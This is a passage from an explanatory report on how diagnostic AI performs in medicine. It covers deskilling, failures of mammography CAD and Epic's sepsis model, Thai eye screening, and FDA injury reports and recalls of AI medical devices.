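Ong and colleagues propose that doctors do a minimum amount of work without AI, possibly under quotas set by hospitals. The FAA advises airlines against quotas for manual flying unless scientific evidence supports the number, and nobody has that evidence for doctors. The colonoscopy studies happen to test the idea of a minimum. After the detector arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without it. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, that much practice did not prevent it. In Japan, where patients were split evenly between rooms with and without AI, doctors kept their skills. Occasional sessions without AI may therefore be too few to prevent deskilling, or may be unnecessary.

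Pilots must train in simulators. Ong and colleagues cite a European requirement of 48 hours every three years, and they want doctors to rehearse cases in which the AI fails. Some eye surgeons similarly rehearse for a rare complication of cataract surgery, though not on a regular schedule. Hospitals could fairly easily build such sessions for image reading, since researchers have shown radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions in experiments. Those experiments measured how often the suggestions misled people. No trial appears to have tested whether repeated practice makes doctors better at catching the AI's mistakes with real patients.

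Unannounced breaks from AI, which Ong and colleagues also suggest, seem to be untested in hospitals. They would show whether a department could cope if its software went down, but not whether a doctor notices a tumour the program has missed, because during a break she knows she has no help.

A few places already test clinicians regularly. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme tests the people who grade its retinal photographs, and Zhou's hospital in California reports each doctor's adenoma detection rate and helps those with low rates to improve. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. This would work for a department, but detecting a decline in one doctor would take a long time. A hospital would need about 800 of a doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 800 from after to have a four-in-five chance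 of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. Doctors in that study averaged 42 before and 34 after.

### Does practice without AI harm patients?

A doctor who practises on patients with the AI off may miss something it would have found, whereas a pilot's mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients. Most of the missed growths would be small. For advanced growths, the difference was about one patient in 100.

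AI may help less in colonoscopy than trials suggest. Doctors at Zhou's hospital tried a detector for three months, found no more adenomas with it than without it, and stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that trials exaggerate the benefit if the doctors in them had been using AI and had become worse without it, although Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking each trial's design. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths.

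How much patients lose when a doctor practises without AI also depends on the doctor's experience. In Norway the detector helped the less experienced doctors and made no clear difference to the others. Results were similar in a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, where AI raised senior trainees' sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1% but consultants' only from 68.5% to 70.5%, a rise that could be chance. Experienced doctors can therefore probably practise without AI with little harm to their patients. The choice is harder for trainees, who most need to learn to work alone but whose patients gain most from AI. Pedersen and colleagues would give detectors to trainees first, while Ong and colleagues would consider keeping AI from trainees until they are competent without it.

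The FAA wants pilots to practise flying by hand in simulators and, on low-risk days, on passenger flights. A second pilot watches, and the crew can turn the autopilot back on if the flying becomes imprecise. But a doctor practising colonoscopy without AI can't tell in advance which patients have no polyps, and nothing alerts her when she misses one.

Radiologists and pathologists can avoid most of this conflict by practising on stored cases. Reading an old scan puts nobody at risk, and because the outcome is known, the doctor finds out at once whether she was right. A hospital can also fill a practice set with cancers, including ones its AI program missed, so a doctor might see more cancers in an afternoon than in months of screening. But she may concentrate harder because she knows it is a test, so a good score doesn't prove she is as careful on an ordinary day.

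Doctors can also practise on current patients by forming their own opinion before they see the AI's, as Vaishya and Vaish recommend for trainees. The patient still benefits from the software.

Colonoscopy is harder to arrange this way because the detector marks polyps while the doctor is searching for them. Recorded videos can teach doctors to recognise polyps, but not to steer the scope or look behind the folds of the bowel. One solution might be to have a colleague watch the detector's screen and speak up only when the doctor has missed a polyp. The editorial on the Japanese study mentions a trial in which a second person monitored the detector, though its purpose was to measure the benefit of AI, not to preserve skill. Clinics that did this routinely would have to pay for another trained person in the room.

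## How has diagnostic AI failed in use?

The experiments on trust and skill involved small groups of doctors and often used cases that researchers had chosen. But clinics have used some diagnostic programs on very large numbers of patients, and researchers have compared the results of a few with what the developers promised. The best-documented examples are software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients, and a program that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes.

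### Early detection software for mammograms

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software meant to catch cancers on mammograms that radiologists would otherwise overlook. It marked areas that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed further tests. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), the early evidence for CAD came from laboratory studies, in which the software marked a high share of the cancers on selected mammograms.

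CAD spread once insurers paid for it. In 2001, American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software eventually cost the United States more than $400 million a year.

A large study of CAD in ordinary clinics did not appear until 2007. Researchers collected the records of 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 American centres between 1998 and 2002, and used cancer registries to find out which women had a diagnosis within a year. Seven of the centres started using CAD during that time, with these results:

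| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the fall in specificity almost certainly wasn't. For each extra cancer CAD found, clinics would call back an estimated 157 more women for tests and do 15 more biopsies. Radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark that pointed to a cancer.

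A follow-up study covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres up to 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, centres that adopted CAD called back slightly more women than before (up from 8.4% to 8.9%), but their sensitivity did not change.

CAD might still have worked better on digital images than on film, or radiologists might have needed time to learn to use it. Lehman and colleagues tested both possibilities on 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. The only increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, from 0.9 cases per 1,000 without CAD to 1.2 with it. This is an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and it often grows slowly or not at all.

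CAD may even have made some radiologists worse. Among the 107 who read mammograms both with and without it, sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were more likely to pass over a visible growth if the software had not marked it. Taib and colleagues found the same with a modern tool. But the 107 radiologists used CAD at some clinics and not at others, so their patients may have differed, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the drop in sensitivity.

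The study came seventeen years after CAD was approved, and by 2012 radiologists were using CAD on 83% of the mammograms in the study's registries. Joshua Fenton, a family doctor and researcher at the University of California, Davis, responded in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* by urging Congress to end Medicare's payments for it. The software could mark cancers, as the laboratory studies had reported, but most clinics bought it before anyone had shown that radiologists who saw the marks would find more cancers.

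### Modern AI in Swedish screening

Researchers in Sweden tested a newer program in a randomised trial, which CAD's American adopters had not done. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI program determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. The program was Transpara, from ScreenPoint Medical, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026).

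Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. That is 12% fewer, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstated the result by reporting that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure.

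Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0). Those extra cancers would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed the same. The next round of screening would probably have caught some of them, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have made the woman ill. The trial would need many more years of follow-up to show whether AI prevents deaths.

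The Swedish result is much better than CAD's, but better software may not be the only reason. Swedish radiologists called back only 1.5% of women without cancer, compared with more than 8% in the American study, so their practice was already very different. Unlike CAD, the Swedish AI helped decide how much attention each mammogram received. The trial cannot show how the same program would perform in an American clinic where one radiologist reads each image.

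### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection and can damage the organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," said Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

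In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software used by more than half of American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic had built it using more than 400,000 patient records from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals began using it, although the FDA had not reviewed it.

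Epic reported that the model's accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021, three years after the model's release. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. It still flagged 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

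A clinician told MedCity News (2021) about a patient whose lung disease set off the alarm by making him breathless and raising his heart rate. Warnings appeared two or three times a day, and the clinician thought they made nurses wonder whether they were failing the patient.

Epic disputed the study, saying in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had not done the tuning that a hospital should do first. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

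The model flagged 183 people with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, and Epic argued more convincingly that it would probably have helped staff catch them. That could be a real benefit, although staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them. Older methods also produce many false alarms. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model flagged 27% fewer patients than one common scoring method. The Michigan study shows that the model was much less accurate than Epic had reported, but it does not show that hospitals would have done better with an older score.

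### How the model learned from doctors' suspicions

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as predicting sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and set the start of the illness at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it had no examples of the cases they missed.

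*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital, counting only the predictions the model made before a certain point.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
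| Also before doctors ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis model seemed to perform well when alerts about patients whom doctors were already treating counted as successes. Its predictions before doctors acted were no better than guessing. The model used antibiotic orders as data, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert for the condition she already suspected.

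The last row may be a little unfair to the model, because early in a stay it has less information to work with, and doctors sometimes order the same tests for other reasons. But even an accurate alert is of little use to the patient if it comes after the doctor has acted.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis or cancer was more common and where patients had more complicated illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

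COVID-19 suddenly changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The rise in alerts looks like distribution shift, since Epic had built the model years before the virus existed. But hospitals had also cancelled routine surgery, which left them with sicker patients who might have set off more alerts anyway. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate.

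### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, with changes that address the main criticisms of the earlier one. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that company documents recommend training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

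The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it on local data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had acted.

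False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60% also excludes anyone who developed sepsis before the model could make reliable predictions, which it can't do in a patient's first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

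The system may be even less accurate for nurses than these figures suggest. Studies usually judge the model by each patient's highest score, but staff receive alerts throughout the day. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version both ways at three Boston-area hospitals. Judged by patient, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each correct one. Judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for each correct one.

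Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a time, such as eight hours. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the model's AUC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. They tested the model without local training, so their result may be too pessimistic for hospitals that train it locally, as Epic advises. It is still a reason for a hospital to test its silencing rule as well as the model.

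Hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence. The University of Michigan did not switch its alerts from the original model to the new one until late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had criticised the original. As of August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, had adopted the new version before Wong and colleagues published the first independent test of it across several health systems.

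None of these studies measured whether Epic's alerts save lives. There is some evidence that a rival system, from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, does. The FDA cleared that system in April 2026. In a study at five hospitals, patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the system's alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so those patients may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

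### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and, without timely treatment, cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 eye doctors, of whom only 200 specialise in the retina. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to an eye doctor. Google developed a program that could read the photographs while the patient was still in the clinic.

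The program had done well on stored images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All were clear enough to grade, so the test could not measure how often the program would fail to give an answer.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Some nurses had to take photographs in poor lighting, which made it hard to get a clear picture. The deep learning system rejected photographs that didn't meet its strict rules on image quality, and the nurse then had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist.

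Rejected photographs can leave more patients undiagnosed than wrong answers do. Suppose 100 patients have eye disease and the program rejects the photographs of 20. It reads the other 80 and correctly flags 76, a sensitivity of 95%. The clinic refers those 20 patients to a specialist, but the hospital is far away and half of them never go. Ten patients then go undiagnosed because their photographs were rejected and four because the program missed their disease, but a test on clear photographs would reveal only the four.

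Rejecting a poor photograph is still a sensible safety feature. But a pilot who can't use autoland can land by hand or fly to another airport, while a patient whose photograph is rejected at a rural clinic may have no alternative. Google could have let the program accept poorer photographs, but it would then have given more wrong answers. Better lighting would have reduced rejections without increasing the number of wrong answers.

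A larger study in Thailand found that the program was accurate in working clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The program correctly judged whether patients had sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases. As a precaution, a specialist also looked at every photograph, so the study doesn't show how the clinics would have managed without one.

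The clinics referred 31.5% of patients because they had eye disease or poor vision, or because the program couldn't read their photograph. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, according to Fudzilla. If it met that target and referred patients at the same rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment, or more than 550 for every eye doctor in the country. An accurate program can therefore move the queue from reading photographs to seeing patients. Emma Beede told NZ Optics, in *Adding a human perspective to AI*, that developers should study such systems in real clinics before deploying them widely.

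### Four causes, and their parallels in aviation

These failures have four main causes, though a single product can suffer from several of them.

| Cause | Clearest example | Nearest aviation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human response: staff don't use the output as designers expected | Mammogram marks that did not help radiologists find more cancers | Crews that dismissed stall warnings |
| Workflow: the product doesn't suit the place or the staff | Rejected photographs in Thai clinics | Emergency procedures that startled crews did not follow |
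| Distribution shift: the patients or data change | Possibly the surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | Speed probes blocked by ice crystals |
| Wrong target: the model learns something other than what patients need | A sepsis model that learned when doctors would act | No close match |

The closest parallel between aviation and diagnostic AI is in how people respond to alarms, because pilots and nurses had similar reasons to doubt theirs. Medicine can learn from aviation here, since engineers and trainers have long studied which alarms crews notice and believe.

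The workflow failures are also alike. Aviation's planners expected a calm crew, and the developers of the Thai program expected clearer photographs than some clinics could take. Watching ordinary users in realistic conditions, as Beede and colleagues did, could have revealed both mistakes.

The parallel with distribution shift is weaker because Air France 447's computers could compare different speed readings, while a hospital usually has only one sepsis model. A jump in the number of alerts is a useful warning, but a model can also become less accurate while the number of alerts stays the same.

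Aviation offers the least help when a diagnostic AI has the wrong target. Engineers can check an altimeter against a known height, but no single test can establish that a patient has sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition that counts patients as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If doctors never suspected sepsis, the patient counted as not having it, and a correct alert would have counted as false. Even the best recent test therefore provides little evidence about the patients who most need an early warning system.

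### Who found the problems

Outside researchers exposed the weaknesses of CAD and the Epic model. The mammography studies relied on publicly funded registries that linked images to later cancer diagnoses. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital used it and kept its scores. But Google's own staff studied the Thai clinics and published what went wrong.

A smaller hospital would struggle to do the same, partly because it sees too few cases. The 2007 mammography researchers estimated that reliably measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms. Wong and colleagues say that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis models without testing them locally.

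The published cases can't show how often clinical AI fails, because they are a selected sample. Researchers are more likely to study a product that hundreds of hospitals use, and journals may be more interested in a striking failure than in a tool that works as expected. That would make AI look worse than it is. But the studies tend to come from large hospitals with the expertise to notice a problem, and failures elsewhere may never be reported.

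Some errors are also much easier to discover than others. If a program misses a breast cancer, the tumour will often appear later and a registry will record it. If a note-writing tool leaves a symptom out of a patient's record, the next doctor may never learn that the patient mentioned it.

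## What do injury reports and recalls show?

The weaknesses of the early mammogram software and the sepsis model came to light because researchers chose to study those products. The law requires manufacturers to report certain failures to the FDA whether or not anyone is studying the product. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), its main tool for tracking the safety of devices already on sale.

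### Who has to report, and what a report proves

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains the reporting rules. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that involve its device, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if it has to act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The rules apply only to medical devices, so they don't cover most note-writing tools.

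An injury report doesn't establish what caused the harm. Either a user's mistake or a faulty device can make an event reportable, and companies usually file before anyone independent has investigated. According to a Reuters investigation, reprinted by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that nobody should assign blame from reports alone.

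MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so a hundred reports about one device could come from a thousand uses or ten million. IATA can calculate an accident rate because it knows how many flights airlines make.

### A few products dominate the reports

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. But the four product types with the most reports in their table account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, which suggests a lower figure. Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found reports for only 36 of 691 devices.

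Two products account for 63% of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes has 319 reports, and DarioHealth's glucose meter, which works with a phone app, has 275. These may not be the worst products, since, as Babic and colleagues point out, their makers may be more careful about reporting.

The FDA sorts reports into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Malfunctions make up 91% of the reports on AI devices and 77% of those on other devices. Two of the 943 AI device reports are classed as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose meter, but neither report links the death to it.

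The reports often lack basic facts. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date, and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. Location is also missing from 90% of MAUDE reports overall, but it matters more for AI because the same program can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Manufacturers sometimes can't fill the gaps. DarioHealth noted in one report that the customer had refused to help it investigate the fault.

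Near misses, which airlines' reporting systems collect, are rare in MAUDE. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described harm and 4% described near misses.

### Failures that fit none of the categories

MAUDE includes reports on the microbe system, the glucose meter and a heart-scan program. The microbe system compares a sample with a library of known profiles, and most reports about it describe a wrong identification. Such an error can be life-threatening, but the reports seldom make clear how serious it was. Many reports on the glucose meter turned out to describe mistakes by users, including one who had used expired test strips.

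The heart-scan report concerns HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterisation. HeartFlow reported an injury, then concluded that an analyst had made the mistake and the software had worked properly.

In each of these reports, someone could point to a particular result that was wrong. A program that works worse on some patients is much harder to report, because the difference in accuracy is not itself a malfunction, an injury or a death. Suppose a heart-scan program is used on 100 men and 100 women who all have dangerous narrowings, and it misses them in 10 of the men and 20 of the women. A cardiologist who comes across one of those 20 women sees a missed diagnosis, which any imperfect test will sometimes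 produce, and has no reason to call it a malfunction. Even if hospitals reported all 30 misses, nobody could work out the two rates without knowing how many men and women with narrowings had been scanned.

Babic and colleagues give a similar example. A program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The program greatly overestimates the group's risk but, as with any risk score, no single patient's result proves the error.

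Useless software may also go unreported, because doctors can simply ignore it, leaving the manufacturer with no event to report. The early mammogram software is a likely example, because it worked as designed but didn't help radiologists find more cancers.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if they have retrained a program or its conditions of use have changed. In these updates, manufacturers would also check whether the program treats similar patients alike. This would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital's patients can change without the manufacturer noticing.

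### The TruDi navigation system

Some of the most serious injury reports concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The system had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

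Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of those cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

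Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026. The same surgeon, who was also a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both patients, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the system.

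The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show that the AI was at fault. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. If surgeons also performed nine times as many operations with TruDi, the risk per operation may not have changed. Surgeons and companies may also report injuries more readily once they have heard of others.

Investigators would need the system's logs as well as the number of operations. The logs might show what the surgeon saw on the screen and whether the AI features were in use, which matters because TruDi tracked instruments before it had any AI. Surgical navigation depends on lining up the patient's head with an earlier scan, and if the alignment slips, the screen shows the instrument in the wrong place. The AI features that Acclarent advertised do a different job, although adding them could have disturbed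 the tracking.

They would also need a comparison group, because sinus surgery occasionally injures patients whatever equipment the surgeon uses. Ideally, this would be similar patients whose surgeons used TruDi without the AI. If serious injuries normally happened in one operation in 1,000 and the AI doubled that, researchers would need about 23,500 operations in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Examining individual cases is therefore likely to give an answer sooner. The courts may already have some of the evidence, but protective orders prevent the public from seeing it.

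### Ultrasound and heart monitors

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may still involve the AI, because the person filing a report may not know why the device failed.

In June 2025 someone reported that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse ultrasound scans in pregnancy, was mislabelling fetal body parts. The report mentioned no harm to patients, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said it did not indicate a safety issue. If the complaint was accurate, a sonographer might easily notice a thigh labelled as an arm, but a subtler mistake could go unnoticed and affect a measurement.

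At least 16 reports concern Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which are implanted under the skin to detect abnormal rhythms. The people who filed them said the monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but none mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the others on how data were displayed and told the FDA that some were due to "user confusion", but declined to explain every case fully.

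Medtronic says the AI in these monitors greatly reduces false alerts while keeping true ones, though it also warns that the AI can misclassify real events. Hospitals notice the drop in false alerts immediately, but they may never learn about a real event that the AI filtered out.

### What manufacturers recall

A recall is better evidence of a fault than a report, because someone has decided that the device needs correcting. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a recall can legally mean either correcting a device that breaks the rules or removing it from sale. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves. A software recall may involve only an update.

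Two other studies counted recalls of AI devices: *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and a letter in JAMA Health Forum, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | AI devices | Devices with a recall | Total recalls |
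|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

The total number of recalls is a poor guide to how many products have problems. One device in Lin's study had 27 recalls, almost a quarter of the total.

Many of the recalls had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list a probe handle that could crack, a faulty lock that stopped a machine from scanning, and grease that left marks on images of the head. Software caused about three-quarters of the recalls they found, but often the problem was an ordinary bug, such as a program that could bring up another patient's images when a doctor compared scans. One recall was for low sensitivity, which is closer to what people usually mean by an AI failure. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence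 and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) concluded that only a few recalls of devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 might have affected the AI itself.

Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers attributed 42% of recalls of AI devices to software design, compared with 7% for all devices with 510(k) clearance. The figure for software-related devices in general was 32%, so the difference mostly reflects how much software AI devices contain. "Software design" can cover both a display bug and a model that misses tumours.

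### Do clinical studies prevent recalls?

Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of devices without one, and 7.2% of devices whose public FDA summary didn't say whether there had been a study. Lee and colleagues also found more recalls among devices with no reported validation. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers behind the letter, told MedTech Dive that they consider missing validation one of the most important drivers of recalls.

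Much of the difference may be due to the kind of device. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. A scanner with built-in AI has many more parts that can break, and its maker may see less need for a clinical study of the AI. The gap narrowed considerably when they adjusted for hardware and other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. The plausible ranges around those figures overlap almost completely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

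"Clinical study" is also a loose term here. Ren and colleagues used data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which found that only 12 of the 505 devices with a study had a randomised one. For about half of the 505, the public summary didn't describe the study's design. These figures are weak evidence that testing devices on patients before sale would prevent recalls, though such testing is sensible anyway.

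Ren and colleagues also report that problems with use, including uses the maker didn't expect, were narrowly the most common kind among recalled devices. Use problems were reported for 12 recalled devices, software problems for 11 and faulty output for 10. The categories come from injury reports and manufacturers' safety notices, not from the recall records, so they don't prove that misuse led to the recalls. But the counts fit with the experiments on automation bias and the experience of the Thai eye clinics, where much depended on how people used the software.

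### Do manufacturers recall AI devices more often than others?

Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls of AI devices happened within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Reuters described this as twice the recall rate, but Lin and colleagues concluded that manufacturers recalled AI devices less often than other 510(k) devices.

Lee and colleagues measured how early recalls came, while Lin and colleagues measured the share of devices that had ever been recalled. AI devices are newer on average, which affects both measures.

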